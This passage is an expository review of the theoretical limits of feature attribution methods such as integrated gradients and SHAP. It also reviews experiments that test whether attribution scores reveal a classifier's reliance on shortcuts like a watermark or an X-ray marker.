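$$\mathrm{Spec}(h) = \inf_{f \in \mathcal{F}^{(0)}} \big[1 - h(\Phi(f))\big], \qquad \mathrm{Sens}(h) = \inf_{f \in \mathcal{F}^{(1)}} h(\Phi(f))$$

Specificity is the probability of keeping the null hypothesis when it is true, and sensitivity is the probability of rejecting it when the alternative is true. Both are worst cases because each is defined as an infimum, the lowest value over the set of networks. If a rule works on a million networks and fails on one, its specificity or sensitivity is its value on that one network. A 5% significance level in classical statistics likewise has to hold for every distribution that the null hypothesis allows.

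A rule that ignores the scores and rejects with a fixed probability $\tau$ has specificity $1 - \tau$ and sensitivity $\tau$, which add up to 1. Bilodeau and colleagues call this random guessing. Their main theorem states that no rule does better in the worst case if it uses only the scores of a complete and linear method:

$$\mathrm{Spec}(h) \le 1 - \mathrm{Sens}(h)$$

Here, an attribution method is "linear" if each feature's score depends only on that feature's own function when the model is a sum of functions of single features. IG and SHAP both meet this condition.

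The theorem needs two assumptions. First, the feature can vary continuously around its value in the film, and the baseline lies at least partly outside the range the auditor asks about. A black baseline and a bright marker satisfy this. If the training data serve as the baseline, a single film with a value outside that range is enough. Second, the set of possible models is rich, meaning that it contains every model that matches $g^{(0)}$ or $g^{(1)}$ within the range and is piecewise linear outside it. ReLU networks of moderate size can represent such functions. The set of linear models is not rich in this sense, and a linear model's coefficients can be recovered from the scores.

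### How different networks get the same scores

The proof shows how to build counterexamples. In one example, the film is at $x = 1$, the baseline is at 0, $\delta = 0.2$, and three networks use only the marker. All three output 0 at the baseline and 0.5 at the film.

| Output for $x$ between 0.8 and 1.2 | Output at 0.8 | Slope from 0 to 0.8 | Marker's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0.5$ (flat) | 0.5 | 0.625 | 0.5 |
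| $0.5 + 2(x - 1)$ (rising) | 0.1 | 0.125 | 0.5 |
| $0.5 - 2(x - 1)$ (falling) | 0.9 | 1.125 | 0.5 |

Every other feature scores 0 in each network. Even with all the scores and the outputs at the film and the baseline, an auditor could not tell whether a slightly brighter marker would raise the output, lower it or leave it unchanged.

In general, a counterexample keeps the chosen behaviour near the film and adds a straight piece outside the range. Tilting this piece changes the average output over the baseline, and can therefore produce any score. A model from $\mathcal{F}^{(0)}$ and a model from $\mathcal{F}^{(1)}$ can thus have exactly the same scores $\phi$. Any rule's specificity is then at most $1 - h(\phi)$ and its sensitivity at most $h(\phi)$, so the two cannot add up to more than 1. Models that behave the same near the film can also have different scores. If the flat network's output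 at the baseline were 0.1 instead of 0, the marker's score would be 0.4, although nothing near the film had changed.

Any summary of a model loses information, so some pair of different models will always share an attribution, as Bilodeau and colleagues acknowledge. They also show that two such models can differ in exactly the respect the auditor is asking about, for any film and any question about a limited range.

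Erasing the marker is a different question because it sets the feature to its baseline value, which the first assumption excludes from the range. When other features also differ from the baseline, AND and OR are enough to show that the effect of erasing the marker cannot be determined from IG scores alone.

Bilodeau and colleagues give an example from medicine. Liu and colleagues studied which eligibility criteria for cancer trials affect the measured benefit of a treatment, and took Shapley values close to zero to mean that a criterion had no effect. The theorem requires features that take more than a few values, so it does not strictly cover this case if each criterion is simply applied or not. The inference is still unsafe. Suppose the result is 1 when exactly one of two criteria is applied and 0 otherwise. If both are applied and the baseline is to apply neither, each has a Shapley value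 of 0, yet dropping either one changes the result from 0 to 1.

### Wrong signs in a simple class

A worst-case result doesn't show how often the scores mislead, so Bilodeau and colleagues also consider functions of one feature of the form $f(x) = ax^n - x$, with $n$ fixed at 2 or more and $a$ drawn from a standard normal distribution. This class is far too simple for the main theorem to apply. At $x = 1$, with baselines for which the average of $x^n$ lies between ½ and 1, they find the score has the opposite sign to the slope between 25% and 50% of the time.

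For instance, take $n = 2$, $a = 1$, and a baseline distribution in which $x$ averages 0 and $x^2$ averages 0.75. The slope at $x = 1$ is $2 - 1 = 1$, so increasing the feature raises the output. The score is the output at $x = 1$ minus the average output over the baseline, which is $0 - 0.75 = -0.75$.

The proof relies on the baseline average of $x$ being 0, a condition missing from the statement of the result. If $x$ instead averages 0.7 and $x^2$ averages 0.6 over the baseline, the signs disagree only about 8% of the time. The result proves that frequent errors don't require unusual functions, but the figure of one in four depends on the choice of baseline.

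### Tests on trained networks

Trained networks might have some structure that makes the scores more useful than the theorem suggests. To test this, Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each of eight datasets. Five of the datasets were tables covering wine, credit approval, chess, proteins in *E. coli* and abalone. The other three contained small images of handwritten digits, clothing, and the animals and vehicles of CIFAR-10. For each network, they picked 20 test examples and moved one feature at a time up and down by as much as a tenth of its range.

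The experiment had two tasks. Recourse means telling someone, such as a rejected loan applicant, what to change. The recourse task was to determine whether raising the feature gave a higher average output than lowering it, and a score above a threshold counted as a yes. The spurious-feature task was to determine whether the output varied more than it did in 80% of comparison cases, and here the threshold applied to the size of the score, ignoring its sign. The true positive rate was plotted against the false positive rate at 40 thresholds for each task.

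IG and SHAP performed close to random guessing in almost all cases. Plain gradients, LIME, and SmoothGrad, which averages the gradient over slightly noisy copies of the input, did much better on some of the tabular datasets. These three methods use only the model's behaviour near the input. On images, every method performed near chance.

These results are a fair warning about common practice, but the recourse rule may account for part of the failure. An IG score contains the factor $x_j - x'_j$, the feature's value minus its baseline value. If the output is $0.5x_j$ and the feature is one unit below its baseline, the score is −0.5, although raising the feature raises the output. Bilodeau and colleagues had rescaled the tables so that every feature averaged 0, and 0 was one of their two IG baselines. With that baseline, the rule gets the direction wrong for every below-average feature, even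 in a model with only positive weights. SHAP has the same problem when the training data serve as its baseline. The other IG baseline set each feature to its minimum, so the factor was never negative, and IG generally did better. An auditor could correct the scores by dividing each one by $x_j - x'_j$. Bilodeau and colleagues did not report testing this correction, though they cite published work that uses SHAP and IG scores to decide which features to adjust.

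The image results provide little evidence about the X-ray marker. They concern single pixels, and each test sampled only ten. A marker covers many pixels, and the auditor wants to know what happens when they all change together by a large amount. Even the plain gradient failed on images, although it is best suited to predicting the effect of a small change in one pixel.

### Where plain gradients do better

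Gradients have one clear theoretical advantage, which is in detecting how a model responds to small changes in a feature. Bilodeau and colleagues argue that for a small enough $\delta$, the gradient separates models whose output changes by at most $\delta\varepsilon/2$ when the feature moves by up to $\delta$ from models whose output changes by more than $\delta\varepsilon$, with specificity and sensitivity both equal to 1. Complete and linear methods still do no better than guessing in the worst case, however small $\delta$ is, because their scores also depend on the model's behaviour far away, near the baseline.

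The proof chooses $\delta$ for one model at a time, and no single $\delta$ is "small enough" for every model in a rich class. A network can be flat exactly at the film but steep very close by, so its gradient is 0 even though it belongs in the sensitive group. One value of $\delta$ works for all models if none of their slopes changes faster than some rate $\beta$. With $\delta = \varepsilon/(2\beta)$, the auditor can put a model in the sensitive group whenever its gradient exceeds $\tfrac34\varepsilon$ in size. Without such a limit on curvature, a plain gradient guarantees nothing about a range of fixed width.

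### Asking the network directly

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the question precisely and then answering it by running the model many times. They prove a guarantee for this approach. Assume that the output never changes faster than $L$ times the largest change in any feature, a property called Lipschitz continuity. The auditor draws $n$ random settings of $p$ features within $\delta$ of the film and reports a dependence if any of them alters the output. If the output is constant, this never raises a false alarm. If the output somewhere changes by $\varepsilon$ or more, they give the probability of noticing as

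$$\mathrm{Sens} = 1 - \left(1 - \Big(\frac{2\varepsilon}{L\delta}\Big)^p\right)^n$$

An output that reaches $\varepsilon$ at one point cannot immediately fall back to 0, so any sample in a small box around that point will reveal the change. The paper's example is a watermark of 10 pixels, a model with $L = 1$, changes of up to 5% in the pixels and a change of 1% in the output. The paper states that about 20,000 evaluations give a sensitivity above 90%, but the formula gives 88% for 20,000 and reaches 90% at about 22,000.

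It also assumes that the box fits inside the range. If the largest change occurs when all ten pixels are at the edge of the range, only a corner of the box lies inside, and the same sensitivity would take over 22 million random samples. A regular grid with three evenly placed values per pixel avoids this problem. It has $3^{10} = 59{,}049$ points, and every point in the range is close enough to one of them that the auditor is certain to detect the change.

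The number of evaluations grows exponentially with the number of features. Twenty pixels would need about 3.5 billion combinations on such a grid, and Bilodeau and colleagues prove that in the worst case the number of queries grows exponentially for any query-based procedure. But an auditor rarely needs every combination of pixel values. If the question is what happens when the whole marker gets dimmer, brightness is a single feature and three evaluations are enough under the same assumptions. This takes fewer evaluations because the question is narrower, and those three cannot reveal a response to some odd pattern within the marker.

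### What an explanation rules out

In *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) ask whether an explanation gives people substantial new information about the model. This is a broader question than whether people can use scores to answer a particular query.

Suppose an auditor knows that the network belongs to some set $\mathcal{F}$ of functions and has seen its output for one film, $x_0$. The functions still possible are those in $\mathcal{F}$ that give this output at $x_0$. Call them $\mathcal{F}_{\text{predict}}$. An explanation narrows them down to $\mathcal{F}_{\text{explain}}$, the functions that would also have received the same explanation. Günther and colleagues call the explanation informative if the narrower set is less complex:

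$$R_n(\mathcal{F}_{\text{explain}}) < R_n(\mathcal{F}_{\text{predict}}), \qquad R_n(\mathcal{F}) = \mathbb{E}\,\sup_{f \in \mathcal{F}} \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n \sigma_i f(x_i)$$

Here $R_n$ is the Rademacher complexity, a standard measure in learning theory of how well the best function in a set matches random labels. Each of $n$ random inputs $x_i$ gets a label $\sigma_i = +1$ or $-1$ by a coin toss. A very flexible set can match almost any labels, while a set with only one function matches them no better than chance.

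The definition excludes empty explanations. An explanation that only repeats the network's output is perfectly faithful, but it rules nothing out. A list of the patient's highest measurements also rules nothing out, because it doesn't depend on the network.

For a linear model, the output and the gradient at one point determine the whole function, so the gradient is as informative as an explanation can be. If the model could be any differentiable function with outputs between −1 and 1, the gradient is not informative at all. We can take any function that fits the random labels and change it in a tiny region around $x_0$ so that its gradient there matches the network's, without changing its values at the other inputs. The same holds for polynomials of unlimited degree, and even for functions that stay very close to a straight line everywhere, if they can have small, steep wiggles, because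 the gradient at one point then reflects only the local wiggle.

Günther and colleagues show that gradient explanations become informative when there are limits on both the gradient's size and how fast it changes, which means low curvature. A limit on size alone is not enough. Polynomials whose degree and coefficients have upper limits meet both conditions. Alternatively, if the gradient's size is limited, it is enough for the provider to attest, as part of the explanation, that the gradient changes only slowly throughout a region around the film.

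SHAP uses far more of the input space than a gradient does, but it has a similar limitation. It is uninformative over decision trees of unlimited depth and becomes informative when depth is limited and $n$ is large enough. The scores at $x_0$ depend on the average output and on the outputs for inputs that share at least one exact feature value with $x_0$. A random new case with continuous measurements almost never shares one, so a deep enough tree can isolate the new cases and give them any outputs without changing the SHAP scores.

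The negative result holds even for sums of one-feature trees, an ideal case for SHAP. There, a feature's score is exactly its own function's value at the film minus that function's average. The score is "uninformative" only in that it does not help predict the model's outputs for random new cases. It is still correct, and may still be useful for a question about the film itself.

### Which of these results reach integrated gradients

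Günther and colleagues analyse the gradient at one point and leave the question open for IG, which they note might behave differently because its path covers more of the space. For a single fixed baseline, their main negative argument still works with a small change. We can take any differentiable function that has the right output at the film and replace it with the network's own function inside a very thin tube around the line from the baseline to the film, with a smooth transition at the edge. The new function has the same IG scores as the network because IG uses only gradients on the line. If there are at least two features, random inputs almost never fall exactly on that line, so a thin enough tube misses them all. The new function therefore fits the random labels exactly as well as the old one did, and IG is uninformative over all differentiable functions too. The argument does not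 directly apply to expected gradients, whose lines start from a distribution of baselines and can fill the space.

IG needs only a limit on the gradient's size to count as informative, which is a weaker assumption than the plain gradient needs. Completeness reveals the output at the baseline, and the limit then restricts the output for all inputs close to the baseline. But an auditor could learn the same thing by running the network once on the baseline. The definition of "informative" counts any reduction in complexity, however small and whatever it concerns, so an informative explanation may still give no information about the marker.

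Low curvature gives IG a more useful guarantee. If the gradient changes by at most $\beta$ per unit of distance, the average gradient along the line cannot be far from the gradient at the film:

$$\left|\frac{\mathrm{IG}_i(x)}{x_i - x'_i} - \frac{\partial F}{\partial x_i}(x)\right| \le \frac{\beta}{2}\,\lVert x - x'\rVert$$

For $4x(1-x)$, the slope changes at a rate of 8 and the distance is 1, so the bound is 4. The average slope is 0 and the actual slope is −4, so the error equals the bound. If the slope's maximum rate of change were $\beta = 0.5$ and the distance were 1, a score of 0.4 for a feature that rises from 0 to 1 would guarantee a slope between 0.15 and 0.65, and the auditor would know its sign. The bound is looser for images because the distance is much larger. If each of $224 \times 224$ pixels differs from a black baseline by 0.5, the distance is 112 and the bound is $56\beta$.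 The sign of a pixel's slope is certain only if its average gradient exceeds $56\beta$.

Taimeskhanov and Garreau (2025), in *Feature Attribution from First Principles*, prove a related result for a whole family of methods. A method that satisfies completeness, linearity and sensitivity (b) gives each feature its gradient times its distance from the baseline, plus the method's score for a remainder that depends on curvature. To keep the remainder small, they assume that a slight change in the model's outputs changes the scores only slightly. IG violates this assumption. Consider the ripple

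$$r(x_1, x_2) = 0.001\,\sin(1000x_1)\cos(1000x_2)$$

The ripple never changes the output by more than 0.001. But integrated gradients (IG) from $(0,0)$ to $(1,1)$ gives $x_1$ about ½ and $x_2$ about −½, because the ripple is steep and the path runs straight across it. Adding the ripple to a classifier would shift the marker's IG score by about ½ and leave every diagnosis practically unchanged. SHAP scores with the same baseline would barely change, because SHAP uses only the model's outputs.

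Taimeskhanov and Garreau think the usual axioms are too restrictive and keep only linearity. They start with functions that equal 1 inside a box and 0 outside, decide how to score these, and build up the scores of other models by adding boxes together. One choice of starting scores leads to

$$\phi_1(x) = \int_0^1 f(x_1, y)\,dy$$

This is the average output when $x_1$ has its actual value and the other feature varies uniformly. Without completeness, the scores no longer add up to a fixed total, so the theorem of Bilodeau and colleagues does not apply to this method. But the auditor still can't answer their question from the scores. If a model uses only $x_1$, then $\phi_1$ is its output and $\phi_2$ is its average output, and two such models can agree on both while one rises at the film and the other falls.

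### Related impossibility results

Bilodeau and colleagues compare their results with similar limits found earlier by three other groups. Suraj Srinivas and François Fleuret proved in 2019 that a complete method cannot be what they call weakly dependent on the input. For a piecewise linear model, weak dependence means that the scores depend only on the weights of the piece that contains the input. The function $2x$, for example, has a weight of 2 everywhere, but with a baseline of 0, completeness requires a score of 2 at $x = 1$ and 4 at $x = 2$. A single set of scores therefore cannot both divide the output among the features and depend only on the local weights.

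Hidde Fokkema and colleagues showed in 2022 that methods whose scores vary continuously with the input can fail at recourse near a decision boundary. For example, a lender's model might accept applicants whose debt is either below one level or above a much higher one. A rejected applicant just below the midpoint should reduce the debt, and one just above it should increase it. The right advice changes abruptly at the midpoint, but a continuous score can only change sign by passing gradually through zero. The failure they prove occurs at particular inputs, whereas the one that Bilodeau and colleagues prove can occur at any input.

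Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022) showed that eight popular methods, including IG, all approximate the model with a simpler function and differ only in the neighbourhood they use and how they measure error. According to Bilodeau and colleagues, Han and colleagues also proved that for methods based on altering the input, there is always some neighbourhood where the approximation fails. In practice, this suggests choosing a method whose neighbourhood matches the changes in question. IG's neighbourhood, the line from a distant black image to the film, is a poor match for small changes around the film.

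### What an auditor can add to the scores

The main objection to the worst-case theorems is that auditors examine trained networks, not arbitrary functions, and training may rarely produce the shapes in the table above. The objection is correct. The theorem of Bilodeau and colleagues doesn't establish how common the misleading networks are, and their experiments measure this only for small changes to single features. But the theorem does show that the axioms can't provide evidence that such networks are rare. Anyone who infers from a score how the output would respond to a change needs that evidence from another source, such as a record of success on similar networks or a known property of the function.

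Monotonicity is one such property. Suppose the auditor knows that the output either never falls or never rises as a feature increases, but not which. Dividing the feature's IG score by the feature's difference from the baseline gives the average slope along the line, and if this is not zero, its sign gives the direction everywhere. The auditor can then exclude the falling network in the table, but not the flat or rising one. Lenders can impose monotonicity when they train a credit model. Monotonicity does not reveal local sensitivity, because a monotone output can still be on a plateau at the film, as in the saturation example.

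Pixels may also be the wrong features, since the brightness or presence of a whole marker matches the auditor's concern much better than a single pixel does. But Bilodeau and colleagues extend their theorem to groups of features, so it still applies when the scores are added up over the marker. Redefining the features does help, because it leaves so few alternatives that the auditor can try them all.

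Limits on curvature and the rate of change are harder to establish. Measuring gradients at many points in a region can expose a violation but cannot rule out a narrow spike between the points. Günther and colleagues suggest that developers could disclose how robust or simple their model is, or supply explanations that hold over a region. They doubt that, without such additions, current methods would satisfy Article 86 of the EU's AI Act, which they cite as establishing a right to an explanation. Such a disclosure only helps if somebody can verify it. *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard* (Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg, 2024) studies a third-party auditor, or a group of users, who pool the decisions and explanations they have received and check them for consistency. It proves upper and lower bounds on the number of queries this takes.

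## Tests on models whose reliance is known

The impossibility theorems don't establish how often attributions mislead people about networks trained in practice. Measuring this requires comparing the scores with the features a network actually relies on, which nobody knows for an ordinary network. Some researchers have tried to avoid this requirement by deleting the high-scoring features and measuring how much the network's performance drops. Others have built or trained networks so that they knew in advance which features the network relied on. An auditor needs to learn from this work how often a feature scores high when the model relies on it (the detection rate) and when it doesn't (the false-alarm rate).

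### Deleting the highest-scoring features

In a deletion test, testers rank the pixels of an image by attribution score, replace the top ones with black or grey, and run the network again. They repeat this with more and more pixels and plot the output against the share deleted. A steep fall counts in favour of the attribution method. The test is popular because it needs no training and only a modest set of images.

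The weakness of the deletion test, as with any method that blanks out pixels, is that the output may fall only because the altered image is unlike the training data. *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation Under the Retraining Scheme*, by Cai, Ardoin and colleagues, traces this objection to a 2019 paper by Sara Hooker and colleagues. It also cites Wang and Wang, who showed that a computer can search directly for the deletion order that lowers the output fastest. That order does extremely well on the test, but it describes how to break the network rather than what the network normally uses.

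### Retraining after deletion

Hooker and colleagues proposed a remedy called ROAR, for "remove and retrain". The tester computes attributions for every image in the training, validation and test sets, deletes the highest-scoring pixels from all of them, and trains a new network on what is left. The new network was trained on images with blanked pixels, so if it does badly, the deleted pixels must have held information it needed. By this standard, many popular attribution methods did no better than choosing pixels at random.

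Cai and colleagues (AAAI 2026) argue that this result is largely an artefact. Under ROAR, accuracy should collapse once the important pixels are removed, which assumes that the original network used everything informative in the image. If a film contains two signs of the hospital and the network uses one, a perfect attribution marks that one for deletion. The new network then learns the other, and accuracy does not collapse.

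They also describe what they call the Sign issue. ROAR deletes the highest scores first, so pixels with large negative scores survive, and these can be highly informative. Suppose a network gives two classes, "kite" and "parachute", equal raw outputs, so that each has a probability of 0.5. A patch of coloured fabric then adds 0.5 to the raw output for "kite" and 2 to the one for "parachute". The softmax function, which turns raw outputs into probabilities, now gives

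$$P(\text{kite}) = \frac{e^{0.5}}{e^{0.5} + e^{2}} \approx 0.18$$

The fabric raises the raw output for "kite" but lowers its probability, so an accurate attribution for that probability is negative. The fabric therefore stays in the image, and the new network can learn to recognise kites by it.

Cai and colleagues reverse the procedure by keeping the highest-scoring pixels and deleting the rest, so high accuracy now counts in a method's favour. Instead of retraining the full model, they adjust only the final layer, which is about 100 times as fast when they use a tenth of the data and a tenth of the training passes. A companion test deletes pixels in order of the absolute value of their scores. The area between the two accuracy curves measures how well a method separates relevant from irrelevant pixels, and would be about 0 for random scores.

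| Method | MNIST, small network | CIFAR-10, WideResNet | STL-10, EfficientNet | ImageNet, ResNet50 | ImageNet, SwinT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 26.0 | −1.4 | −0.4 | 2.8 | −5.0 |
| SmoothGrad | 39.5 | 5.2 | 0.9 | 9.6 | 14.4 |
| IG | 72.5 | 20.0 | 21.7 | 21.5 | 3.3 |
| IG with added noise | not tested | not tested | not tested | 30.1 | 30.1 |

Under ROAR, with 90% of the pixels removed, the first three methods had all done worse than random on the three smaller datasets. Under the new tests, IG clearly beats the other two on four of the five networks, but on SwinT, a transformer, it is barely distinguishable from random.

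Cai and colleagues suggest two reasons for the collapse. SwinT's output may be flat along most of the path, so IG averages mostly near-zero gradients. Interactions between features may also cancel. For $(x_1 - x_2)^2$ with input $(1,1)$ and baseline $(0,0)$, both gradients are zero along the whole path and IG gives both features 0, although setting either one to 0 changes the output from 0 to 1. Adding noise moves the points off the path, which would explain why the noisy version did so well.

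The new tests are an improvement, but the argument for them is partly circular. Cai and colleagues expected integrated gradients (IG), on theoretical grounds, to outperform the other methods, and when it did so on the small datasets they took this as a sign that the tests work. When IG did worse than other methods on SwinT, they concluded that IG had failed. The tests also fill deleted pixels with IG's own baseline value, which favours IG over methods that have no baseline. In the tests' favour, the small-scale rankings were the same whether the researchers retrained the whole network, fine-tuned it or adjusted only the last layer.

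Keeping only the top pixels is also risky because the shape of the kept region can reveal the class. If a useless method highlighted the left half of every cat picture and the right half of every dog picture, a retrained network could tell the classes apart by which half was missing.

Full retraining measures how much information about the label remains in the pixels, which is a property of the data. Freezing the hidden layers brings the test closer to the original network, because retraining can then use only the features that network already computes from the kept pixels. Neither version shows whether erasing the marker from one film would change that film's diagnosis.

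### Networks trained on images with missing parts

Another way to make deletion fair is to train the network on incomplete images. Robin Hesse and colleagues did this in 2023 with FunnyBirds, a set of artificial birds whose class depends on their combination of beak, eyes, feet, tail, wings and body. The training images include birds that lack some of these parts. A tester can then remove a wing, fill the gap with the true background, and measure the change in output without showing the network anything unfamiliar.

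Miró-Nicolau and colleagues extended this design in September 2026 to silhouettes, tables and time series. For silhouettes, the correct attribution for each part is the drop in output when that part is removed, which is counterfactual dependence. They trained the last layers of a ResNet50 on 47,000 silhouettes of 47 kinds of bird and compared six attribution methods with the measured drops. On a measure of overlap where 1 is perfect, IG and DeepLIFT both averaged 0.38, and the plain gradient scored almost the same. IG's scores had a standard deviation of 0.43, close to the largest possible for that average, so it must have scored either very high or very low on most birds.

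A second measure tests whether relevant pixels score higher than randomly chosen ones, with 0.5 being chance. IG scored 0.51, against 0.93 for LIME and 0.85 for a version of SHAP. LIME and SHAP had an advantage because they scored whole segments of the image, and the segmentation had already separated the bird from the background. Their overlap scores were lower than IG's, so a method could find the bird without identifying the parts that mattered.

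The tabular test uses a different sense of reliance. The table has three features between 0 and 1, and the network learns to output 1 when

$$0.5\sin\!\left(\tfrac{\pi}{2}x_1\right) + 0.25\sin\!\left(\tfrac{\pi}{2}x_2\right) + 0.125\sin\!\left(\tfrac{\pi}{2}x_3\right) > 0.6$$

Miró-Nicolau and colleagues define a feature's true importance as the change in output when the feature drops by 0.01. This change is almost exactly a hundredth of the gradient, so it is not surprising that the plain gradient came first, with an overlap of 0.98. Integrated gradients reached only 0.64.

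At the input $(1,1,1)$ the sum is 0.875, well above the threshold. Lowering any feature by 0.01 leaves the output at about 1, so all three have a true importance of about 0 on this test. But setting $x_1$ to 0 lowers the sum to 0.375 and reverses the decision. IG's lower score shows that it is a poor measure of local sensitivity, which it shouldn't be used to measure. The score is little evidence of how well IG identifies features whose removal matters.

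The bird test is closer to an auditor's problem, since the network learned from images and the tester removes a visible object. But a hospital's classifier has not trained on films with missing markers, and real films have no record of what lies behind the marker. Removing one part at a time also misses redundancy, as in the OR example.

### Randomised networks

In 2018, Julius Adebayo and colleagues proposed a simpler check that doesn't require knowing what the model relies on. They replaced a trained network's weights with random values, layer by layer, and compared the attribution maps before and after. A map that stays the same cannot be evidence of anything the network learned. Guided backpropagation, a popular way to make sharp saliency maps, produced maps that changed very little.

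The IG formula shows how a map can look sensible even when the network is random. If the gradients are noise of about the same size everywhere and the baseline is black, the map is that noise multiplied by each pixel's brightness, so bright objects remain visible. A doctor might recognise the ribs in such a map and conclude that the network had relied on the chest.

Gal Yona and Daniel Greenfeld argued in 2021 that the tasks in the original experiments confounded the check's results, so a method could appear insensitive to the network because of the images. Alexander Binder and colleagues showed in 2023 that uninformative maps can score very well on such checks. In the extreme case, a method that returns fresh random noise every time would pass, because its maps always change. Passing the check is therefore weak evidence of faithfulness, though failing it can disqualify a method.

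*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, by Maxime Méloux and colleagues, points out that several kinds of interpretability method, including attribution, can produce plausible explanations of untrained networks. The title refers to a brain-imaging study in which a standard analysis made a dead salmon appear to respond to pictures of people. The paper recommends testing an explanation against explicit alternative hypotheses. The auditor could, for example, compute the marker's score for an untrained network too, and trust the original score only if it is clearly higher.

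### Planted shortcuts

An experimenter who controls the training data can force a network to use a particular feature. Suppose the labels are assigned by coin toss and a marker appears on every image labelled 1 and no others. A network that ignores the marker can be right on only half of new images on average, so one that is right on 95% must be using it. Yilun Zhou and colleagues developed this idea in 2022, changing both the labels and the images in real datasets so that high accuracy proved that a network relied on the planted feature. They found deficiencies in every kind of explanation they tested, including saliency maps. High accuracy shows that the network relies on the marker on average over many images, but not that it used the marker on any particular one.

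In 2022, Adebayo and colleagues ran a harder test, in which the person reading the explanations did not know what the shortcut was. The methods were ineffective in this test, especially for shortcuts that are hard to see, such as a blurred background. Attributions also sometimes indicated reliance on a shortcut in networks that did not use it. The auditor in the X-ray case has an easier task because they already suspect the marker, but they face the same risk of a false alarm.

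A February 2026 study by Clark and colleagues examines false alarms in detail, starting from a famous 2019 result. Sebastian Lapuschkin and colleagues had applied layer-wise relevance propagation to a classifier of horses and cars, and the map highlighted a photographer's watermark that appeared mostly on one class. Many people took this as proof that attributions expose shortcuts. Clark and colleagues tested whether the map would have highlighted the watermark even if the classifier had not relied on it.

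They took 9,600 photographs of cats and dogs and made three training sets. In the confounded set, a pale, translucent watermark appeared on 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats. In the balanced set it appeared on half of each, and in the third it never appeared. They trained small convolutional networks on each set, with five random starts for each of five data splits.

The networks trained on the confounded set learned the shortcut. Their AUROC, the probability that a random dog gets a higher "dog" output than a random cat, was 0.92 on similarly confounded photographs but only 0.79 when the watermark was equally common on both animals. The networks trained on the balanced set scored 0.89 on both test sets.

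Clark and colleagues then computed attributions for the same test photographs with and without the watermark. They divided the average absolute score of the watermark's pixels by the average over the whole image, so a value of 2 means that the watermark's pixels scored twice the average. The results for IG on photographs of cats were as follows.

| Training set | Watermark present | Watermark absent |
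|---|---|---|
| Watermark mostly on dogs | 1.89 | 1.11 |
| Watermark on half of each | 1.72 | 1.03 |
| No watermarks | 2.44 | 1.17 |
| No network: edge-detection filter | 1.79 | 1.07 |

Integrated gradients (IG) highlighted the watermark for every network, and most strongly for networks trained without watermarks. A simple edge-detecting filter, which doesn't use the network at all, gave similar values. Across the three sets, the presence of a watermark in the photograph explained 64% of the variation in IG's values, while whether the network was trained on confounded or balanced data explained 2%.

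That 2% makes IG look slightly worse than it is, because it pools photographs with and without the watermark, and an auditor would look only at those with it. The published standard errors imply that the values for watermarked cats have a standard deviation of about 0.24 within each of these two training sets. If the values are roughly normally distributed, an auditor who raises the alarm above 1.8 would do so correctly on about 64% of photographs for the confounded networks and falsely on about 36% for the balanced ones. But the same rule would raise the alarm on about 97% of photographs for the networks trained without watermarks. These estimates also slightly overstate how well the rule would work, since the published values are averages over five networks and an auditor has only one.

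The lesson depends on what counts as reliance. Clark and colleagues know which networks were trained with a watermark that was informative about the class, but they did not report how the watermark changed the output for each photograph. The networks trained without watermarks had an AUROC of 0.90 on clean photographs and 0.87 when half the photographs had a watermark, so the watermark changed some outputs. A high score for such a network may correctly indicate that its output would change without the watermark, but wrongly suggest that it learned the watermark as a shortcut.

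Taking absolute values also discards the sign of each score, which an auditor would use. A watermark that the network uses as a shortcut should push the output towards "dog" on nearly every photograph, while an unfamiliar or irrelevant one might push it either way. Summing the signed scores over the watermark could therefore separate the networks better than these results suggest, though the study did not test this.

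A further experiment reversed the pixel encoding, so that 0 stood for white and 1 for black. The pictures looked the same, and the newly trained networks were as accurate as before. Yet for the confounded and balanced networks, IG now gave the watermark a lower share when it was present than when it was absent. Clark and colleagues conclude that attributions depend more on the raw pixel values than on the network. The baseline can explain much of this result for IG. The library's default baseline is 0, which is black under the usual encoding and white under the reversed one, and a white baseline lowers the scores of pale pixels. Clark and colleagues deliberately kept the default settings, so they did not try other baselines.

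They found the same pattern with a shortcut that covered the whole image. In 30,000 photographs of animals and vehicles, they darkened half the animals and brightened half the vehicles. The AUROC of networks trained on these pictures fell from 0.97 to 0.64 when brightness was no longer correlated with class. Yet IG's attributions differed little between these networks and those trained without the shortcut. For both, IG gave the lightness channel more credit in bright pictures than in dark ones.

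The watermark study is the closest of the experiments here to the X-ray case, because it used real photographs, a realistic artefact and networks that learned the shortcut through ordinary training. But it used only one type of network for each task, each with three convolutional layers, and a hospital's classifier would be much larger.

### Networks that follow a known rule

A planted shortcut shows that a network uses one feature, but not what else it uses. In chemistry, researchers can specify the entire labelling rule. In 2019, Kevin McCloskey and colleagues, including one of the inventors of IG, labelled molecules by rules such as whether they contained particular fragments, trained networks on the labels and applied IG. Some networks reached perfect accuracy on held-out molecules but had learned spurious correlations, and the researchers could construct molecules that these networks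 misclassified. A network trained on labels from a known rule therefore may not follow that rule, so when an attribution disagrees with the rule, either the attribution or the network may be wrong.

*WOMBAT* (Matuszek, Zieliński and colleagues, 2026) removes this ambiguity by setting the weights of 14 networks by hand instead of training them. Each is a graph neural network, in which every atom receives messages from its neighbours along the bonds, and each detects one motif, a particular arrangement of atoms. The simplest motif is a carbon with one hydrogen, a double bond to an oxygen and a single bond to another atom. One unit in its network responds to a carbon with one hydrogen and the double bond, and another responds to a carbon with one hydrogen and the single bond. The output is 1 if both units are active on the same atom. The researchers tested each network on molecules with its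 motif and on more than five million without it, many of them chosen to resemble it, and found no errors.

The right answer for a molecule is the set of all atoms that belong to a copy of the motif. Removing them all takes the output from 1 to 0, and keeping only them leaves it at 1. The output therefore depends counterfactually on these atoms as a group, though removing a single atom may not change the output if the molecule contains two copies of the motif.

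In the version of the networks whose output cannot exceed 1, IG ranked every motif atom above every other atom in 98,815 of 99,029 molecules (99.8%), and was perfect on 11 of the 14 motifs. A sampled version of SHAP, tested on far fewer molecules, ranked 86% of them perfectly. The plain gradient failed on these networks because of saturation. Another version of the networks, which ended with a maximum over the atoms, detected the same motifs equally well, but IG was perfect on only one motif because a maximum passes gradients to only one copy of the motif.

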